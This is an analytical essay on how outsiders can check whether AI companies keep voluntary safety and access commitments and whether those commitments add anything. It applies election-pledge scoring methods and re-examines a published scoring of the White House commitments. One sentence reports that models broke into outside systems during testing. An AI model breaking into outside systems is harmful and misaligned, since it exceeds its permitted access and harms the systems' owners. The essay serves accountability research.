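# How to check whether voluntary AI safety and access commitments are kept and whether they add anything

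## What AI companies have promised and what there is to check

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company was not legally required to make. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems have made many, often jointly and often at government-hosted events. They have promised to test models before release, guard them against theft, publish what they can do, and hold back any that are too dangerous. Some promises are access commitments, in which a company agrees to let others use or examine something, such as a model before release, computing power, or AI services for poorer countries. A few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. No public body has the general task of checking whether companies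 keep their promises. Academics, non-profit groups and journalists do this work, relying mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

### The main sets of promises

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced the first large set of commitments, which seven companies had agreed to. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists all eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments were to develop watermarks or similar signs for AI-generated content, report publicly on what their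 systems can and cannot do, prioritize research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies and examined which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without any of its eight promises applying. By September the wording had changed to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues also found that nobody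 had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. On the day the commitments were announced, Associated Press reporters noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing.

Later in 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies, under Japan's presidency, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code contains 11 actions, many of them close to the White House list. It has no signatories, though organizations "may endorse" it. The G7 left monitoring for later, and that job went to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. Since February 2025 companies have been able to describe their own practices in a standard form, and the first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima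 AI Reporting Framework*. When a simpler version opened in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to fill it in. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organizations accepted at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, go further than either. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must decide when a severe risk from its models would be intolerable and explain how it will keep the risk below that point. It must also publish the result as a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Just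 before that summit, MLex (2025) reported four more signatories, bringing the total to 20.

The promise to publish a framework is easy to check, and METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM, which had summarized its existing governance practices. The frameworks contain further promises, and companies revise them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

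Governments obtained more promises from AI companies in the autumn of 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. On September 29 six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The accord had no deadlines until December, when Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by December 31, 2026, and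 to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They have set no deadline for the auditor to finish. The December list names SpaceX where the September signatories included Elon Musk's xAI, so anyone checking will first have to establish which company's auditor to look for.

Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they had not agreed on shared risk limits. In early December, several developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse traced the principles to a meeting with King Charles III two months earlier.

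| Promises | Date | Companies and other developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | White House |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | White House |
| | July 2024 | Apple | Wang and colleagues |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 2023 | No list of signatories | G7 |
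| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | From the US: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. From elsewhere: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
| | February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | MLex |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Mascellino |
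| Paris Call | November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Stanciuc |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | LaCasse |

### Four kinds of promise

The promises differ in what would count as keeping them, so it helps to sort them into promises about conduct, outcomes, resources and access.

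A commitment to test a model before release is about conduct, meaning that the company says it will do a particular thing. The evidence is usually in the model card or system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests. A reader can see whether the card describes any tests, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the tests were any good.

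When a company commits to an outcome, it is responsible for the result, however it gets there. The clearest case is in the Seoul commitments, where the signatories agreed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is probably the most important promise in any of these documents, and it is very hard to check. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. If a company never announces that it has held a model back, outsiders cannot tell whether no model came near the threshold or one did and the company released it anyway.

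Outsiders can count money, staff and computing power, but the joint commitments contain no figures for checking whether companies have provided the resources they promised. The White House signatories committed to "investing in" cybersecurity, which any spending on security would satisfy. The Seoul signatories committed to assigning "sufficient resources" to their safety work, but only each company can say what is sufficient.

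Access commitments are easier to check in one respect, because a tester outside the company who was supposed to receive a model early can say whether it arrived. But the wording is again a problem. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Without a record of how much access testers had in October 2023, almost any later arrangement could count as deeper.

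A single sentence can also mix kinds of promise. When a company promises testing by independent experts, it promises conduct, but the experts can do little without access. The company might hire them on time and then show them very little. The same problem applies to the auditors due by the end of December 2026.

### Three questions to ask of any promise

Follow-through is whether a company did what it said it would, in full and on time. Additionality is the part of the action that would not have happened without the commitment. Relabeling is counting existing or unrelated activity toward a commitment by giving it a new name or category. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, as an invented example shows.

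Suppose a company announces in January that it will have 50 safety researchers within a year, and the following January it reports 50. The company appears to have kept its promise.

Now suppose that someone gets the staff lists. Twenty of the 50 people were already doing safety research when the company made its promise, so the team has grown by 30. Ten of those 30 moved from the spam-filtering group and still filter spam under a new job title. Without this relabeling, the growth is 20. The company had approved 15 of those 20 posts the previous autumn, before anyone there had thought of a public promise, and would have filled them anyway. It therefore hired only five people because of its January promise. Even the follow-through now looks doubtful, since a reader who does not accept spam filtering as safety research will count 40 people, ten fewer than the company promised.

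A second company also starts with 20 safety researchers and promises 50, though it had no plans to hire more. A year later it has 40, all doing safety research. It has broken its promise, but the promise added 20 researchers, four times as many as at the company that reported success.

The 15 planned hires do new safety work, not relabeled existing work, but the promise did not cause the company to hire them. To exclude them from the count, a checker needs to measure the increase against a baseline, a level of activity that stands in for what would have happened without the promise. An outsider who knows only last year's headcount will use 20 as the baseline, while someone who has seen the hiring plan will use 35. Follow-through can sometimes be checked from documents alone, but checking additionality always involves estimating what would have happened otherwise, and the company usually holds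 the best evidence for that estimate.

Anthropic published its first safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so it had met that part of the Seoul promise before making it, and the summit cannot be the reason the framework exists. The summit may well have influenced companies that published later. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. But new laws were also coming. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", linked the fuller versions to approaching compliance dates in the United States and the European Union. IBM's summary of its existing practices might have been a case of relabeling, but METR did not accept it as a framework. The Seoul signatories also "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", which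 for a company that already followed them is a promise to continue.

As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each item, partly to show whether they had changed their practices at all. The White House commitments did not require such a report.

### Three fields with longer experience

People in three other fields have faced these questions for decades. Political scientists compare what parties promise before an election with what they do in government. Rich countries have promised "new and additional" money to help poorer ones deal with climate change, and researchers have argued ever since about how much was new or additional. Donor governments report their foreign aid to the OECD, and critics dispute what they include. In all three fields, the promises are public, the promiser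 often reports on itself, and outsiders have worked out ways to check, some of which carry over to AI. Each field also differs from AI. A government carries out most of its election pledges through laws and budgets that anyone can read, while an AI company does most of its safety work in private. Climate finance can be added up and compared from year to year because it is money, but there is no such unit for testing a model or securing its weights. The OECD's committee of donor countries defines what its members may count as official development assistance (ODA), whereas each AI company still decides for itself who counts as a safety researcher.

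## Turning a promise into items that can be tested: the method of election-pledge research

Political scientists who check election promises first have to decide which statements count as promises, before they look at any evidence. Gerald Pomper published one of the earliest such studies, on American parties, in 1968. Researchers in other countries followed, often with their own definitions, which made their results hard to compare. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) was the first large-scale comparison to use common definitions, and covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

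### How the scoring works

The researchers start with a party's manifesto, the program it publishes before an election. Coders, people trained to classify text, pick out each statement that commits the party to a future action or outcome. Softer wording such as "we favor" counts as well as "we will", provided the party's support is unequivocal.

Researchers then keep only the statements precise enough to test. Thomson and colleagues define a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome that someone could later show to have happened or not. "We support fair treatment for all" fails this test. So does a promise that the government will show respect for families, however firmly the party words it.

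The coders need each pledge's exact text, since a small change in wording can change the verdict. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) discusses the British Conservatives' pledge to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". Anyone can check the official statistics to see whether net migration fell below 100,000. If the party had promised to bring migration "under control", no figure could have shown whether it kept the promise.

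The next step is to search for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other records. Someone who knows the country then codes the pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. A party that promised 1,000 new police officers and hired 600 would get "partially". The code depends only on the result. Thomson and Schneider attribute the failure of the migration pledge to European free-movement rules, employers' demand for migrant workers and economic shocks, but these do not change its code.

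Because this takes judgment, the researchers measured coder agreement, or how often two people scoring the same evidence separately reach the same answer. In one test, nine researchers marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Of the 99 statements that at least one researcher marked, a pair of researchers both marked 74 percent on average. Agreement in tests within single countries ranged from 80 to 94 percent, though some of those tests used a broader definition of a pledge. In another test, seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 randomly chosen pledges, and pairs agreed on 93 percent on average.

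The experts found it harder to agree on what the promises were than on whether parties had kept them. But the 93 percent figure somewhat overstates how reliable the verdicts are, because the specialist on each country had already collected the evidence for each pledge and given it to the others. The test showed that people usually reach the same verdict from the same evidence, but didn't check whether they would have collected the same evidence themselves. This matters more for AI companies, because the evidence is scattered across blog posts, policy documents and system cards.

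### How many pledges parties keep

Governing parties at least partially fulfilled about 60 percent of their pledges, but the rate differed greatly between parties that governed alone and parties that shared power. The counts below come from an earlier manuscript of Thomson and colleagues' article, and that manuscript covered slightly fewer pledges than the article itself.

| Governing parties | Type of government | Pledges at least partially fulfilled |
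|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One party, with a majority | 86% (494 of 575) |
| Sweden | One party, without a majority | 87% (112 of 129) |
| Sweden | Coalition, with a majority | 68% (92 of 135) |
| All 12 countries | All types | 59% (5,044 of 8,547) |

Governing parties in Austria and Italy, where coalitions are normal, typically keep only about half of their pledges, according to The Conversation's *Do politicians break their promises once in government?* Thomson and colleagues put the figure for the president's party in the United States at over 60 percent.

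The researchers also compared types of government after allowing for economic growth, time in office and several other factors. The odds that a party would keep a pledge were about a third as high in a majority coalition as in a single-party majority government. A party that governed alone was no less likely to keep its pledges if it lacked a majority in parliament. Parties also kept more pledges when the economy grew and when their government lasted longer. A low score can therefore mean that a party was weak or unlucky, and the researchers do not treat it as a measure of honesty.

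An AI company that has promised to publish its test results doesn't need anyone else's vote to do so. This makes it more like a British single-party government than a Dutch coalition partner, so keeping 60 percent of its promises would be a lenient standard.

These rates count partly kept pledges as kept. One reason is that the Italian and Spanish studies did not separate them from fully kept ones. The share of pledges kept in full is lower. A tracker of AI promises that gives half marks should show how much of its total comes from those half marks.

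### Promises to leave things as they are

A party that promises not to raise the retirement age can keep its word by doing nothing. The coders mark such status-quo pledges separately. Of the 8,547 pledges by governing parties in the manuscript, 755 were of this kind, and the parties at least partially fulfilled 671 of them, or 89 percent. The rate hardly varied between types of government, so it gives little information about what helps a party keep its promises. Thomson and colleagues left these pledges out when they modeled the reasons for success, but did not consider them trivial, since a promise to preserve something can matter a great deal to the people who depend on it.

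Excluding status-quo pledges lowers the overall rate only from 59 to 56 percent, because they are just 9 percent of all pledges. The effect could be much larger for AI companies. The "current best practices" that the Seoul signatories affirmed match the eight White House commitments one for one, and nine of the 16 original signatories had already made those commitments. If those nine companies were keeping their commitments, that part of the Seoul text required nothing new of them.

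It also creates a risk of double counting. A tracker that scored both documents and added up the results would credit these nine companies twice for the same conduct. Thomson and colleagues faced a similar problem when coalition partners had made the same pledge, and counted it once in their models.

Even the promise to publish a safety framework was a status-quo promise for Anthropic, which already had one. A checker can mark such cases by recording, for each company and each item, whether the company was already doing what the item required when it signed.

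### Promises by parties that lost

Much of a party's program may be carried out even if the party loses the election. In Germany, 45 percent of the opposition parties' pledges were fulfilled at least in part. Thomson and colleagues suggest several reasons. The governing parties may have made the same pledge, or the measure may have been so uncontentious that any government would have taken it. Governments also adopt popular ideas from their opponents and take the credit.

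This gives a rough idea of how much promised change happens even when the party that promised it is out of power. If nearly half of the losing parties' pledges can be fulfilled, a governing party that keeps 60 percent of its pledges cannot claim that it kept all of them because it held office.

The comparison is only rough, partly because opposition parties have some power. In the United States, the party that had lost the presidency held a majority in Congress for most of the period, and a relatively high share of its pledges were fulfilled. Opposition pledges also seemed to do better under coalitions and minority governments, which often need outside votes. More importantly, a losing party's promise can still have an effect, because a government may act on a popular idea to keep an opponent from winning votes with it. This makes the opposition figure too high as an estimate of what would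 have happened with no promise at all. If opposition parties promise harder things, as they might when they do not expect to have to deliver, that would push the estimate too low.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that did not sign. If that company tests its models just as the signatories do, signing may have changed little, or the company may be copying the signatories to keep its customers. Choosing a better baseline requires more information than either comparison provides.

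### Why most people think politicians break their word

In a recent international survey, only 22 percent of respondents on average agreed that the people they elect try to keep their promises (Müller 2019, *Accountability and the Democratic Mandate*). Yet about 60 percent of election pledges are fulfilled, and researchers call this mismatch the "pledge puzzle".

News coverage probably explains some of it. Müller classified almost 500,000 statements about promises in newspapers from Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and found that the papers reported 1.5 to 2 times as much on broken promises as on kept ones. I expect coverage of AI companies to lean the same way, since a missing safety report is more newsworthy than one published on time.

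Voters and researchers also seem to mean different things by a promise. Müller asked 90 non-specialists, who were given instructions, to code sentences that nine specialists had already coded. The non-specialists saw promises in many more of them. A voter may remember "respect for families" as a broken promise when no researcher counted it as a promise. Naurin (2014) applied three common definitions of a promise to Sweden and found that the choice of definition made no significant difference to the results. All three definitions came from researchers, however, so the public's broader idea of a promise could still explain part of the gap.

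People know somewhat more about particular pledges than their general cynicism suggests. Thomson, Pétry and colleagues found in *Citizens’ Evaluations of Pledge Fulfillment in Six Countries* that citizens' judgments of 36 specific pledges matched the record 62 percent of the time. In Müller's summary of five surveys, by contrast, 57 percent of respondents were either wrong or unsure. People in the six-country study did better on pledges that the media had covered heavily. Supporters of the governing party tended to assume that it had kept its word, which misled them when it had not.

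### What the percentage leaves out

The standard score may also miss something the public is right about, because most studies count every pledge equally. A minor administrative reform therefore weighs as much as leaving the European Union. In *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, Mellon, Prosser and colleagues (2019) used a survey experiment to estimate how central voters considered each promise in the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. With these weights, promises on Europe counted seven times as much and those on immigration five times as much. PoliticsHome reported that the government had delivered 69 percent of its manifesto with equal weights, but only 48 percent with the public's weights. It had carried out four of the ten pledges that the public considered most important.

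For AI promises, somebody would have to choose the weights, and voters may not be the best judges of how much a security measure matters. Equal weighting is also a choice, because it counts a promise to fund research on social risks as much as a promise to withhold a dangerous model. A tracker can publish the score with equal and unequal weights, along with the answers for each item, so that readers can apply their own weights.

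Untestable promises cause a different problem because they drop out of the score. A company that makes ten promises, eight of them too vague to test, and keeps the other two will score 100 percent. Vagueness can benefit politicians too. Thomson and Schneider found in experiments that politicians lose less support for breaking a vague pledge than a precise one, and that mainstream parties write vaguer programs in countries more exposed to the world economy. Checkers should therefore report any score alongside the share of the original promises they could not test.

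### One Seoul clause, item by item

Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a narrow question about what a company had done. A checker can divide the Seoul commitments in the same way. The second of the eight numbered paragraphs covers thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies "will" set thresholds and assess whether their models have crossed them. The thresholds "should" also reflect outside advice, fit international agreements, and come with an explanation and examples. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

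The checker should list the models in scope, with dates, before looking at how the company handled them. The commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, a signatory whose best model is less capable than the leading models has no model in scope, and a model can fall out of scope when a competitor releases a better one.

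The deadline also needs some interpretation. The text sets one only for the framework, but the UK government said companies would release the thresholds before the French summit as well. A checker could reasonably give more time to the four companies that joined later, but should say so.

The commitments allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and companies judge for themselves when this applies. Anyone checking the commitments must therefore record "no public evidence" separately from "not done". The promise in the fourth paragraph, not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, needs another answer, "not triggered", for companies whose models have never come near those thresholds.

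With those rules in place, the paragraph on thresholds gives seven questions.

| Question | Deadline | Scope and conditions | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the company published a threshold for a severe risk? | February 2025 summit | The company chooses the risks | A dated copy of the framework |
| 2. Could an outsider tell whether a model had crossed it? | Same | Each threshold; "should" | Two coders separately write down what result would count as crossing it, and agree |
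| 3. Has the company explained how it chose the thresholds? | Same | Each threshold; "should" | A passage in the framework that gives reasons |
| 4. Has it given specific examples of intolerable situations? | Same | At least two, as the text uses the plural; "should" | The examples themselves |
| 5. Did outsiders advise on the thresholds? | Before publication | Home governments only "as appropriate"; "should" | A named adviser who confirms it |
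| 6. Has the company assessed its model against the thresholds? | None in this paragraph; the first paragraph requires a risk assessment before deployment | Each frontier model | A system card, dated no later than the release, that gives the result beside the threshold |
| 7. Does it monitor how close the model is to a threshold? | None; continuing | Each frontier model | Repeated results with a stated margin, or internal records |

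The requirement to fit "relevant international agreements" is not in the table because the text does not list the agreements, so a company could always reply that the one it had ignored was not relevant. "Severe", "adequately mitigated" and "trusted actors" also cannot be tested unless the checker defines them, and the result then depends partly on those definitions.

The most serious gap is the word "intolerable", because each company sets its own thresholds for it. A company could set them so high that no model would ever reach them and still get a yes on all seven questions. The questions test whether thresholds exist and whether the company uses them, so whether they are strict enough has to be judged separately.

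How the checker reads the word "should" has a large effect on the score. Election researchers accept soft wording such as "we favor", and by that standard all seven questions stay in. A stricter checker might read "should" as a recommendation and keep only questions 1, 6 and 7. A company that has published clear, well-explained thresholds with examples and outside advice, but has never assessed a model against them, scores five out of seven under the looser rule and one out of three under the stricter one. The checker needs to choose and publish the rule before seeing any company's answers.

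## Scoring AI companies from public documents: the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues treated the eight White House commitments much as election researchers treat a manifesto, judging each of the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for 480 judgments in all. They relied only on what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. The scores therefore describe the companies as they were almost two years ago, even though the paper was last revised in September 2025. Anyone who wants to quote them as current should look for a later scoring first.

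### From eight promises to 480 answers

Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. The one on protecting model weights has three: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator. To earn the point for limiting access, for example, a company has to restrict access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

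The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies as evidence. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit an indicator, and read the pages it found. They left out news reports, leaks and outside analyses so that each company would control its own score through what it published. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

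Two of the four authors separately answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. Where they disagreed, all four discussed the question and settled on an answer. They published every answer with a short reason so that other people can check their work.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 4 points (13.3 percent), though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Membership explains a little of this gap, because the researchers gave each member two points for exchanging information through the Forum. Early signatories also scored higher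 than late ones.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
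| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Some points were much easier to get than others. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a product would do anyway. They also all got the point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for testing their models for every risk on the White House list. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft missed it partly because Wang and colleagues found no sign that they tested whether a model could copy itself. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

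A company's total score also depends on how many indicators the researchers drew from each commitment. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. When Wang and colleagues weighted all eight commitments equally, the overall average was 48 percent and Microsoft moved ahead of Google.

### Averages that do not match

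The average score given in the abstract is 52, 53 or 54 percent, depending on the version of the paper. The company scores listed in the text add up to 252 out of 480 points, or 52.5 percent.

The average for protecting model weights also appears as two figures, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each on this commitment, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other companies earned none. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

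Palantir probably explains the higher figure. In the appendix, the researchers gave it all three points for protecting weights because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With those points, the total is 11 out of 48, or 22.9 percent, but Palantir has zero in the results by company. The appendix also gives Salesforce 16 points overall, while the text gives it 15 and a chart gives it 14. The points in the appendix add up to 256, or 53.3 percent, which is the average in the main text. The researchers seem to have changed a few answers without updating every figure. The 17 percent and 52.5 percent figures fit the company scores the researchers list.

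### Points for promises that did not apply

A larger problem affects the highest average score, 92 percent, which was for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. This commitment covers only sound and images, and the flagship models of eight companies produced neither. Wang and colleagues gave these companies the points automatically, which they say accounts for much of the average.

A fairer method is to leave out questions that do not apply. Wang and colleagues did not do this calculation, but their published scores make it possible. Leaving out four questions for each of the eight companies removes 32 points from the total available and up to 32 from the total earned. The second figure is a maximum because the appendix shows Salesforce without one of its four points. Subtracting the full 32 from both totals gives 220 out of 448, which lowers the average from 52.5 percent to about 49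 percent.

| Company | Score listed by Wang and colleagues | Recalculated without the automatic points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 42% |
| Cohere | 43% | 35% |
| Adobe | 37% | 37% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 37% |
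| Inflection | 37% | 27% |
| Palantir | 37% | 27% |
| Scale AI | 37% | 27% |
| Apple | 13% | 13% |

Recalculating the scores barely changes the average, but it does change the lower half of the ranking. Adobe makes an image generator and built a tool for checking where content came from, yet it originally scored below Cohere, which automatically got all four points because it had nothing to mark. After the recalculation, Adobe is slightly ahead. Amazon also got one automatic point, for audio, which is too little to matter here.

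The indicators on reporting flaws have a different fault. The White House text lets companies either set up a bounty (a payment to outsiders who find flaws) for their AI systems or include AI in an existing bounty program. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so a company that kept its promise by doing one of them got half marks. This happened to Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta. Giving full marks for either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34 to 50 percent, a calculation that is also not in the paper.

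### How far the two coders agreed

The two coders gave the same first answer in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6 percent), which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". But with only two possible answers, two people guessing would also agree quite often.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Wang and colleagues do not report it, but a rough estimate is possible from the final scores, in which 52.5 percent of the answers are yes. Two coders who said yes that often, at random, would both say yes in 27.6 percent of cases (0.525 × 0.525) and both say no in 22.6 percent (0.475 × 0.475). They would therefore agree about 50.1 percent of the time by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most there could have been:

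(0.756 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.51

The coders' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. On a widely used scale this is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" begins at 0.61. The estimate is approximate because each coder's own share of yes answers may have differed from the final share.

Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements mainly on the commitments' vague wording and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. They worked out their criteria during scoring as disagreements came up. The 75.6 percent agreement therefore comes from a first attempt, and two people using the finished criteria might agree more often.

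Some scores were still inconsistent after the researchers discussed them. Google got the point for limiting access to weights because it restricts its systems to staff with a business need. Cohere said it restricted its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it for their role, but got zero because infrastructure is not the same as weights. For Amazon, the researchers recorded no evidence of testing by outsiders, but elsewhere in the same table they noted that Amazon had reported such testing without giving the results.

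Because 117 answers were in dispute at first, a difference of one or two points between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, means very little.

### What a zero means, and what a one means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have done the work and either not disclosed it or described it too briefly.

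Scores for external testing depended heavily on how companies described it. IBM hired another company to attack its Granite model and look for weaknesses, but scored zero because it did not explain how the testers worked. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in one public testing event in 2023. Apple said it used internal and external testers, but scored zero on all three testing indicators.

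Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a company that published nothing broke its promise. But it accounts for only 40 of the 228 zeros in the study. The other 188 are for things a company could have done without telling anyone. Even some of the 40 are debatable. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety tests, but each got a zero because the tests did not cover severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons.

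A score of one usually rests on the company's own account, so it doesn't prove that the company kept the commitment either. The researchers gave credit for a step toward a commitment even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

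Outside reporting casts doubt on some of OpenAI's points. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by Transformer a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for testing, but they used a different model and excluded news reports. The Transformer article also quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who follows AI companies' safety work, as saying that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, citing the company's 2023 announcement of the program. If Stein-Perlman was right and the program had not changed by December 2024, OpenAI should lose both points, which would lower its score to 76.7 percent, level with Google and behind Anthropic.

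A score of one also does not mean that the company did anything new. Meta's two points for helping with society's greatest challenges are based on pages it published in 2022, the year before it made the commitment.

### Should silence count as failure?

Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that these were prominent public promises, made by companies that say they support transparency. The rule also treats all companies alike, and a company that has done the work can easily gain the point by publishing evidence. Eight of the 16 companies had already published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. Anthropic keeps a page that lists each of its promises and what it has done about it.

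Leaving indicators without public evidence out of the score would also reward companies for withholding information, because a company could get 100 percent by publishing evidence on its three best indicators and nothing on the other 27.

The main objection is that the companies did not promise to publish most of this information. A company may help a thief if it describes in detail how it guards its model weights, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or another company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with government, because their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute were public. Another company could have briefed officials regularly in private without getting the point.

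On security, Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can evidently disclose something without giving much away. That is a good argument for publishing a short statement that an insider-threat program exists. But the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, so the 17 percent figure does not measure security.

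The rule also favors companies that are good at writing reports. A large company with a policy department can document everything it does, while a small one may do the same work without writing it up. This could explain part of the big developers' lead, though the study cannot show how much.

A lack of public evidence should therefore count as failure only where the company promised to publish. For the other seven commitments, the checker should record "no public evidence", as with the Seoul clause. A company with ten such answers can improve its record by publishing evidence, and readers will not mistake those answers for ten broken promises.

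### Asking the companies

When public documents don't show whether a company kept a commitment, another option is to ask the company. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues, all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for reporting flaws. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions from documents.

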